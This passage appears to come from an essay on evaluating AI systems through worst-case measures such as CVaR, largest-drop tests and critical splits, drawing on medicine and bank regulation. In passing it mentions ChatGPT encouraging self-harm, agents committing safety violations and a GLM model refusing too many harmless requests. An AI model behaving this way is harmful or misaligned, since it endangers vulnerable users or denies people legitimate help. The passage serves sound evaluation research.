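|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 53.2 |
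| Mistral Large 3, SimpleQA | −1.8 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 10.0 |

Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on average from text that contained no information, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 21.5 points. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another, so a list of fragile questions for one model would not help much with another.

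Much of a raw tail figure can be noise. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang drew 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and the added text had no effect, the worst tenth would still appear to fall by about 28 points by chance. To correct for this, they resampled the answers given without the added text, calculated the tail that noise alone would produce, and subtracted it. The figures in the table include this correction.

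Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that worst-tail degradation does not count a serious error that occurs both before and after a change. Reynolds simulated a test in which the worst tenth of cases had an expected loss of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, under both conditions. The estimated worst-tail degradation was 0.0013, while the estimated loss among the riskiest tenth was 0.7911. The simulation shows that the two measures can differ by about 0.79, but it does not show how common such cases are.

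An evaluator therefore needs to report both the largest declines and the worst outcomes. Reporting the largest declines would have shown TENT's losses, and the worst outcomes would include a case where ChatGPT encouraged self-harm both before and after an update.

### Testing the largest drop and fixing critical tasks in advance

The largest drop among several tasks will look bad partly by chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, provide a test for this, designed for models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. For each task $i$, they count the questions that only the original model got right, $b_i$, and those that only the compressed model got right, $c_i$. If the two models are equally good, each of these disagreements is a coin toss. The standardised drop is

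$$z_i = \frac{b_i - c_i}{\sqrt{b_i + c_i}}$$

They take the largest $z_i$ over all tasks and simulate how often coin tosses alone would produce one as large. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain ($p$ = 0.21), but the largest drop on a single task was significant ($p$ = 0.014). The study included 13 compressed versions, so one such result could be a coincidence. It still shows how a developer could investigate a loss on a single task when the overall figure gives no reason to suspect one.

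Evaluators can also name the critical outcomes before testing. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example of a law firm considering an AI research assistant. Lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite before they see the assistant's draft. The firm also treats any citation to a source that cannot be found as a failure that no number of good memos can offset.

Reporting each split that experts name as critical on its own line would complement a low quantile. In the 20-split example, the 10% quantile is 88%, so a report with only the mean and that quantile would look reassuring. If experts had named the collapsed split as critical, its line would have shown 8%.

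Red lines also have limits. Reynolds notes that finding no such citation in 200 memos doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Experts can also name only the failures they foresee, and they probably would not have foreseen Rehberger's website.

### Agents with the same mean and different tails

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reported three figures beyond the mean for eight models. Each model had to fetch records from a deliberately faulty data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Each model had 50 runs, using ten random seeds for each of five tasks. The seed determines the data and the faults. A score of 1 means the submitted records were exactly right.

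| Figure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of runs (CVaR) | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs above 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The means are almost equal, but Haiku never failed completely and GPT-5 did. Neither model is better at both tails, since GPT-5 also had more runs above 0.9. A user might reasonably prefer GPT-5 if they check every result and repeat the bad ones, but would have reason to prefer Haiku if they cannot check the results.

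A single run could account for the whole 0.08 difference in CVaR between the models. The worst 20% consists of ten runs, so one run that scored zero instead of 0.8 would lower CVaR by that amount.

The worst runs were still useful because the researchers investigated them. On the task with duplicate records, GPT-4o alternated between perfect scores and zeros. It solved the task in 14 of 30 further runs, and it had corrected a wrong page number in all 14 of those runs and in none of the 16 failures. Failing to correct the page number is a specific fault that a developer can try to fix, and neither the mean nor CVaR would have identified it.

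A tail figure is also useful only if the scores it summarises are accurate. The benchmark's original scoring program checked the form of a submission and gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987 out of 1. Under that program, even the worst run's score would not have shown that records were invented.

### A safety score of 0.99

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness measures how well it copes with faults, changes of format and rephrased instructions. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often it breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much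 less than accuracy over two years.

Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups and omits safety. They explain that safety violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon", so good results elsewhere could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat safety separately, as a hard constraint against any deterioration.

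That decision is sound, but the separate safety score has the same weakness:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the most serious. An agent with a 1% chance of a maximum-severity violation on each task scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that commits only minor violations, on 4% of its tasks, also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent would commit about 100 maximum-severity violations and the second would commit none.

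Reporting the two factors separately helps in this example. The first agent complies with the rules on 99% of tasks but gets 0 for harm severity, the worst possible result, while the second gets 96% and 0.75. But the severity figure is an average over violations, so one catastrophic violation among 99 minor ones lowers it only from 0.75 to about 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues' chart of violations by severity class is a better guide, because the catastrophic one would appear in its own category.

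The weights are another problem, because the most serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, although a leak of customers' data can do thousands of times more damage than a small billing error. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product of frequency and average severity, but warn that the harm from agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A small test will then usually underestimate the average severity, because it is unlikely to include any of the worst failures.

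The safety results of Rabanser and colleagues come from a customer-service benchmark with 26 usable tasks, which each agent attempted five times under normal conditions. Even if all 130 attempts were independent, an agent with a 1% chance of a catastrophic violation on each attempt would have a 27% chance of committing none.

### How readers respond to relative and absolute figures

Most experiments on this question come from medicine. In 2011, Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies with 83 comparisons for Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*. Readers perceived a risk reduction as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and more persuasive (by 0.66) when they saw it in relative rather than absolute terms. They understood the two formats about equally well. Health professionals responded much as the public did, which suggests that expertise does little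 to reduce the effect.

How a fall in risk is reported can greatly affect decisions. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a patient. 68% said they would take a drug to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% would take one to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit the same fall in risk, from 2% to 1%. The second also refers to survival instead of death, so the difference doesn't come only from using absolute figures.

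An agent whose safety score improves from 0.98 to 0.99 has halved its expected harm, but readers may dismiss the change as trivial, much as the doctors did. They could also dismiss a drop from 0.99 to 0.98. Reporting failures per 10,000 tasks (from 200 to 100, if all are of the highest severity) avoids both this problem and the exaggeration of "50% safer".

Readers may not ask for the more informative format. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects on Patient Choice Be Evaluated?* reports a randomised online trial in which 51% of 770 participants preferred the relative figure to five absolute formats.

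The Cochrane review supports reporting both starting and final rates, but it cannot show that officials or companies would make better decisions about AI if they saw a worst-split result or CVaR. None of its studies involved policy makers or measured what people went on to do, and it covers only research published up to 2007.

### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Banking offers a precedent for changing an official risk figure. Regulators used to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses according to *value at risk*, a quantile. At the 99% level, it is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed in 99% of periods. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, found that value at risk failed to capture tail risk and gave banks an incentive to take more of it. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) confirmed a plan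 to replace it with *expected shortfall*, the bankers' name for CVaR, over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Suppose a bank holds a position that loses nothing in 99.5% of periods and $100 million in the other 0.5%. Value at risk at the 99% level is zero. Expected shortfall averages the worst 2.5% of periods, a fifth of which contain the loss, and gives $20 million. If the bank doubles the position, value at risk is still zero, while expected shortfall rises to $40 million. A bank that must hold capital only against value at risk can keep adding to this position without holding more capital.

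AI developers could face the same incentive if customers or regulators judged them by a quantile. In the 20-split example, a developer could let the last split fall from 8% to zero without changing the 10% quantile, but CVaR over the worst 10% would fall from 48% to 44%.

The Basel Committee's final rules, issued in January 2016, added other requirements to the new formula. *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the new measure as expected shortfall under stress, so banks have to calibrate it to a period of severe losses. The 2013 proposals also required trading desks to compare their forecasts with actual losses every day and to use a standard formula if their models performed badly. The committee did not accept banks' own models for securitised products, which had caused heavy losses in the financial crisis.

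The banking precedent is strongest on incentives, because a reported figure influences the risks people take. It is weaker on measurement, because banks can check their forecasts against daily prices, while an AI developer may have no observed catastrophes to check against. Even with daily prices, some banks worried that they had too little data to estimate expected shortfall safely.

### What official guidance asks for

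Pan and colleagues describe the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as organisational guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. They also describe a more recent NIST draft on testing, called TEVV-Athlon, which has four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations for the context, apply the measurements and question the resulting evidence. They mention no statistic that either document requires, whether a mean or a tail figure. Their account is short and may omit such a requirement, so it doesn't settle whether any official guidance on AI includes one.

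Pan and colleagues themselves consider mean task success the least informative evidence because it hides exposure and severity. Among other measures, they recommend reporting the share of tasks on which all of several attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent attempts will succeed ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

Other industries set explicit targets for rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A regulator that adopts such a target therefore also has to accept evidence from design analysis and tests of individual components.

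### Noise, cost and the choice of splits

The noise in the tail figures above is a good reason not to rank similar systems by their tails without an interval. But, as with worst-group accuracy, the noise is rarely large enough to hide a collapse. Comparing systems question by question reduces it considerably. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for typical compressed models, treating the two accuracies as independent would overstate the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of about 2.2.

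Cost is a more serious objection when the measure requires repeated sampling. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang needed 40 answers per question, or up to 20,000 for each model and benchmark, half of them with 10,000 extra tokens of input. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions whose results never change in repeated runs. Doing so nearly halved one benchmark and kept 86% of the questions on which one compressed model's result differed from the original's. That is efficient for estimating a typical loss, but a rare severe failure could be among the 14% that were discarded. Some tail figures require no extra runs, because a developer who has computed a mean over 20 splits already has the result for the worst split.

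The choice of splits can hide a failure completely. If the evaluator in the 20-split example merges the splits into four equal groups, the worst group scores 72%. With two groups of ten, the worse group contains nine splits at 88% and one at 8%. Its average is 80%, the same as the baseline, so the worst-group result shows no loss. Kübler and colleagues' test of the largest drop also depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks, but their pooled test, which treats all questions as one large task, does not.

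If evaluators fix the splits before testing, they can't choose flattering ones afterwards, but developers can still tune a system to a known test. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which they could mislead decision-makers. One, which they rated 0.8 out of 1 for severity, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. A tail figure is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on only a few results, and a developer can keep testing new versions until those results happen to be good.

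### Rewarding excessive caution

Systems that do very little score well on a tail figure that counts only harmful actions. One example is the GLM model whose training reduced harm most but made it refuse too many harmless requests. Reporting the tail for both harmful actions and refusals of harmless requests would fix this. For a medical assistant, that would include the worst advice it gives and the group of patients whose legitimate questions it refuses most often.

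Decision-makers can also be too cautious, for example by rejecting any method that makes even one split worse. This rule would reject TENT because of fewer than 700 additional errors in the six harmed conditions, even though TENT classified nearly 100,000 more of the 750,000 corrupted images correctly. That would be a bad decision unless those errors are exceptionally dangerous. With 20 noisy splits, the rule would also reject almost every method that leaves accuracy unchanged, since about half the splits would appear worse by chance.

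A company could instead tolerate losses of up to, for example, 2 points on ordinary splits and none on splits that experts have marked as critical. It could use a larger test for the critical splits so that the result is not determined by noise.

### A results statement for the 20-split example

A short statement can include the average and still make the collapse obvious. It should name the failing split, give the rates before and after, and give the number of versions the developer tried. It should also list what the test did not measure, particularly exposure and severity.

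Suppose that the 20 splits are kinds of photograph, the collapsed one contains pictures taken at night, each split has 1,000 images, and the developer tested only one version of the method. The statement could read:

> We advise against using the new method on night photographs. It classifies about 8% of them correctly, compared with 80% for the old system. On each of the other 19 kinds of photograph, accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. Mean accuracy over all 20 kinds rose from 80% to 84%. We chose the 20 kinds before testing, used 1,000 images of each and tried one version of the method. Its true accuracy on night photographs is probably between 6% and 10%. We have not measured how often users submit night photographs, how much harm a wrong answer does, or how the method performs on other kinds of image.
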